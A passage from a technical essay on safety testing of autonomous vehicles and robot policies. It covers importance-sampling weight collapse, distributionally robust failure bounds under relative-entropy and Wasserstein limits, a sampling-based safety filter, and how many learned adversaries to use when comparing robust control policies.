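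Suppose the old errors were independent and uniform on [−3, 3], and the new model makes them independent and standard normal. The weight at each step is 6φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density. Under uniform draws, this weight averages 0.9973 and its square averages 1.6925, so each step keeps a share of 0.9973²/1.6925, or 0.588. Over T steps, the share is 0.588^T. The other two rows of the table are for a much smaller change, from one normal distribution to a slightly wider one.

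| Old errors | New errors | Effective share, 10 steps | Effective share, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−3, 3] | Standard normal | 0.49% | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Standard normal | Normal, standard deviation 1.1 | 80% | 10% |
| Standard normal | Normal, standard deviation 1.2 | 34% | 0.002% |

At ten steps, 10,000 uniform runs are worth about 49 runs from the new model. The loss is different for a crash estimate because only crashes contribute to it. The 10,000 uniform runs would contain about 25 crashes, which by direct calculation are worth fewer than two equally weighted crashes. The uniform runs also contain no crash with an error beyond 3 metres.

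At a hundred steps, nothing useful remains, but the effective sample size, n_eff, may not show this because its formula can't give a value below one, however poorly the distributions match. If 10,000 runs have an n_eff of two or three, a handful of them determined the result.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, reweight old runs to train policies, and warn that the weights can collapse to zero or explode. They calculate weights over short windows instead of whole trajectories and cap the largest weights. This keeps training stable but is poorly suited to safety estimates, because capping the weights of failures lowers the estimated failure probability, and a short window can include a failure but miss the disturbance that started it.

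### When the disturbance model is uncertain

Often the tester can't say which p is right. The simplest response is to repeat the estimate under every plausible p and report all the results. Lagoa and Barmish give a small example of a weight on a spring whose stiffness lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Its average response to a slow push is 2.31 if the stiffness is uniform over that range, and 2.00 if it is normal and tightly concentrated in the middle. The choice of p matters far more in the sensor example, where the crash probability ranges from one in 950,000 to one in 15. Averaging such results would hide the disagreement. Reporting them separately shows the tester what to measure next, which in the sensor example is whether the errors persist.

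A list of models covers only the possibilities that somebody thought of. Distributionally robust methods instead bound the failure probability for every distribution within a fixed distance of p, and the bound depends on the distance measure.

With relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst case has an exact form. If the system fails with probability P under p, the highest failure probability P* within a distance η solves

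P* ln(P*/P) + (1 − P*) ln((1 − P*)/(1 − P)) = η,

provided that η is less than ln(1/P). The worst distribution makes all failing trajectories more likely by the same factor.

This can be very pessimistic. For independent standard normal errors, a limit of η = 0.1 raises the worst-case crash probability from one in 950,000 to 1.2%. A constant bias of 14 centimetres at every step is also at distance 0.1, but raises the crash probability only to about one in 115,000. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair of errors is at distance 0.153. Widening the limit to include it raises the worst-case probability to about 1.7%, although the car crashes only once in 3,500 runs under that model.

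Yet relative entropy also excludes plausible alternatives, because it is infinite for any distribution that can produce something p can't. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, point out that two models can produce the same samples with high probability and still be infinitely far apart. If a sensor rounds its errors to whole millimetres, for instance, their distribution is infinitely far from a continuous normal distribution. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) shows the same problem in a five-state model where the nominal probability of a catastrophe is zero, so no finite limit on relative entropy allows that catastrophe any probability.

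Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far probability has to move. In the two-outcome case of *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, a catastrophe with probability P is a distance D from the safe outcome. A Wasserstein limit of ε then allows a catastrophe probability of up to min(1, P + ε/D), even if P is zero.

### One bound and its use in control

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, prove a bound that a tester can apply with ordinary random runs. Let H(x) be the safety margin of a run, which is negative if the run fails. Suppose that changing the disturbances by a distance of 1 changes the margin by at most L. Let Q be any distribution within a distance β of p, measured by the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far even the rarest trajectory can move. Then

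Q(H(x) < 0) ≤ p(H(x) ≤ Lβ),

where each side is the probability of the event in brackets. The proof is short:

1. Since Q is within β of p, each trajectory x drawn from Q can be paired with a trajectory x′ drawn from p that is no more than β away.
2. If x fails, its margin is below zero, so the margin of x′ is at most Lβ.
3. Every failure under Q is therefore paired with a run under p whose margin is at most Lβ, so such failures can't be more common than such runs.

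The tester draws from p as usual but counts near misses as failures. If 459 runs all keep a margin above Lβ, the tester can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1% under every distribution within β of p. This makes a clean test much more informative, provided the true distribution is within β of p.

In the sensor example, the margin is 15 minus the sum of the ten errors. L is √10 when changes in the errors are measured by straight-line distance. The bound is exact because shifting every error by the same amount achieves it.

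| Radius β | Equivalent constant bias at each step | Worst-case crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 1 in 950,000 |
| 0.5 m | 0.16 m | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 m | 0.32 m | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 m | 0.63 m | 1 in 330 |
| 3 m | 0.95 m | 1 in 25 |

Cherenson and colleagues use the bound while a vehicle is moving. Their safety filter simulates the next few seconds many times and hands control to a cautious backup policy before too many of the simulated runs come close to failure. Under noise measured from recorded laps, a simulated racing car safely completed 76% of 50 half laps with its ordinary controller alone and 92% with the filter. For an F-16 flying through a canyon, the filter raised the rate from 40% to 88%.

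Only part of these gains comes from allowing for a wrong p. In a test with a simpler vehicle and 25 starting positions, the filter kept 92% of runs safe with a radius of only 0.01 and 96% with a radius of 0.5, a difference of one run. Most of the benefit in that test apparently came from taking noise into account at all. The larger radius also lengthened the average trip from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

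The bound requires a value for L, which some policies don't have. If a planner switches from yielding to pulling out at a certain measured distance, a tiny change in the error can change the margin by metres. For the racing car, Cherenson and colleagues set L to 2.0 based on 100 recorded laps, so the guarantee holds only if that value is high enough.

Other recent work applies such limits to different parts of an autonomous system. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) designs controllers against an adversary that may pick any disturbance distribution within a Wasserstein limit at each step, so it can push in the same direction every time. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) bounds the probability that a trajectory leaves its predicted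 region when the distribution shifts. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) train policies against worst-case changes to recorded state transitions, so they don't need to disturb a real machine during training.

### The radius is also a choice

The obvious objection is that the tester has replaced an uncertain p with an uncertain radius. In the sensor example, raising β from 1 to 3 metres raises the bound more than 400-fold. Cherenson and colleagues accept that an unknown radius can be treated as a tuning parameter that trades performance against robustness. That is reasonable for designing a controller, but a regulator would want to know why the tester didn't choose a larger radius.

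One reply is to derive the radius from evidence. According to Blanchet and Murthy, any pairing of the true process's outcomes with the model's outcomes gives an upper limit on the distance between the process and the model. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) bases part of its radius on an adaptive controller that provably keeps the vehicle's behaviour close to the nominal model. The rest depends on the number of recordings of the vehicle's surroundings. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) takes its range of possible obstacle positions from a perception network's estimate of its own uncertainty, so the tester has to trust that estimate.

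Data alone give a tight radius only when there are few disturbances. In general, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of N recordings and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of disturbances. With ten disturbances, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many recordings.

Another reply is to report the largest radius at which the system still passes. If the acceptable crash probability is one in 1,000, the car in the sensor example passes up to β = 1.65 metres, which corresponds to a constant bias of 0.52 metres. A sensor engineer can much more easily judge whether a half-metre bias is plausible than whether a radius of 1.65 is right.

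Neither reply helps if the chosen distance excludes the alternative that matters. The persistent normal error is infinitely far from the independent one by the ∞-Wasserstein distance, because its rarest trajectories would have to move without limit. It is also infinitely far by relative entropy. A Wasserstein distance based on the average squared movement puts it 3.7 metres away, but the worst distribution within 3.7 metres crashes the car 73% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the persistent error. If persistence is the worry, simulating it directly is better. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) offers a compromise that applies several distance limits at once, each with its own measure of how two paths differ.

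### How many adversaries to try

A learned adversary's strength depends on its settings, such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues (September 2026) studied how this affects comparisons between policies that control simulated walking and running robots. The adversaries altered the robots' observations within fixed limits.

In one study, researchers trained six kinds of robust policy and attacked each with 432 configurations of the PA-AD adversary. The 5% of configurations that reduced reward the most overlapped little between policies, so the settings that work best against one policy are often ineffective against another. A tester who tunes an adversary on one policy and reuses it on a second may therefore make the second look safer than it is.

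Trying few configurations has a similar effect. If only 2% of configurations can exploit a weakness, a random sample of 30 will miss it 55% of the time, and a sample of 200 will miss it 2% of the time. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200 adversaries per policy, while Andam and colleagues used 2,328. When they tried random subsets of 7 to 56 configurations of another adversary, none beat the strongest attack from the full grid, though larger subsets came closer. They don't re-rank the policies for each number of configurations, so the evidence that rankings change with that number is indirect.

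Among five policies attacked with all 432 PA-AD configurations, the top-ranked policy depended on how the rewards were summarised. A policy that some attacks made fail catastrophically ranked first on both mean and median reward. A policy with no such failures ranked first on lowest reward and on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst few per cent of attacks. The ranking can also depend on the share of attacks that CVaR covers. On the Walker2d robot, Andam and colleagues' own training method beat an older one, SA-Reg, when CVaR covered the worst 2% of attacks or fewer, but lost to it when CVaR covered a larger share.

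For safety testing, the tail is the better score because one configuration that reliably breaks a policy is enough to show a weakness. But it isn't a probability of failure, because the worst 5% of a grid depends on which settings the experimenter included. Adding a hundred weak adversaries would change the score even if the policy stayed the same. Andam and colleagues also used the same full set of attacks to choose each method's training settings and to compute its final scores, so the policies may do worse against new attacks.

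### Dividing one test budget

Since each adversary misses something, a tester might divide the runs among a uniform adversary, draws from p and a learned adversary. If each gets a third of the runs, finding a given failure takes at most about three times as many runs as it would with the best adversary alone, and the tester needn't know in advance which is best. This assumes that the learned adversary is already trained. If it gets only a third of its usual training budget, it may never become effective.

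Mixing also limits the importance weights. If a share a of the runs comes from p and the tester calculates weights from the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 1/a, which prevents one unusual run from dominating the estimate. In the sensor example, 540 runs with every error shifted by 1.5 metres give a 10% standard error. If half the runs come from p instead, the tester needs about 1,200 runs for the same standard error, but no weight can exceed 2. If the learned adversary misses a rare failure, the draws from p will almost certainly miss it too. The tester must also be able to calculate every component's density, which rules out many diffusion models.

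Some experiments show that different adversaries find different failures. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) tested one lunar-lander policy by varying the sideways and vertical forces on the craft at the start. An evolutionary search and a fuzzing search, which mutates inputs that have already exposed weaknesses, each found particular clusters of failures. Random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when pushed down and to the right. It could cover the whole range because only these two forces varied.

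Andam and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for learned adversaries. They compared three families of attack on six kinds of policy for each of three robots, which gave 18 cases. Robust SARSA was strongest in 10, SA-RL in seven, and PA-AD, which had the most configurations, in one. Some of the margins were tiny, but testing with only one family would sometimes have missed the strongest attack.

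Reserving runs for each starting situation can also help. Wang and colleagues first trained a single adversary for all four directions at their intersection. Collisions from the north were much more frequent and dominated its training data, and it missed failures from the other directions, so the team trained four adversaries instead.

This evidence supports mixing only indirectly. Gross and colleagues ran their three searches separately, and Andam and colleagues mixed only learned adversaries. No study appears to have compared a mixture of uniform, model-based and learned adversaries with each one alone, using the same total number of simulations, including those used for training. The best way to divide the simulations is therefore unknown, and an equal split is an untested hedge.
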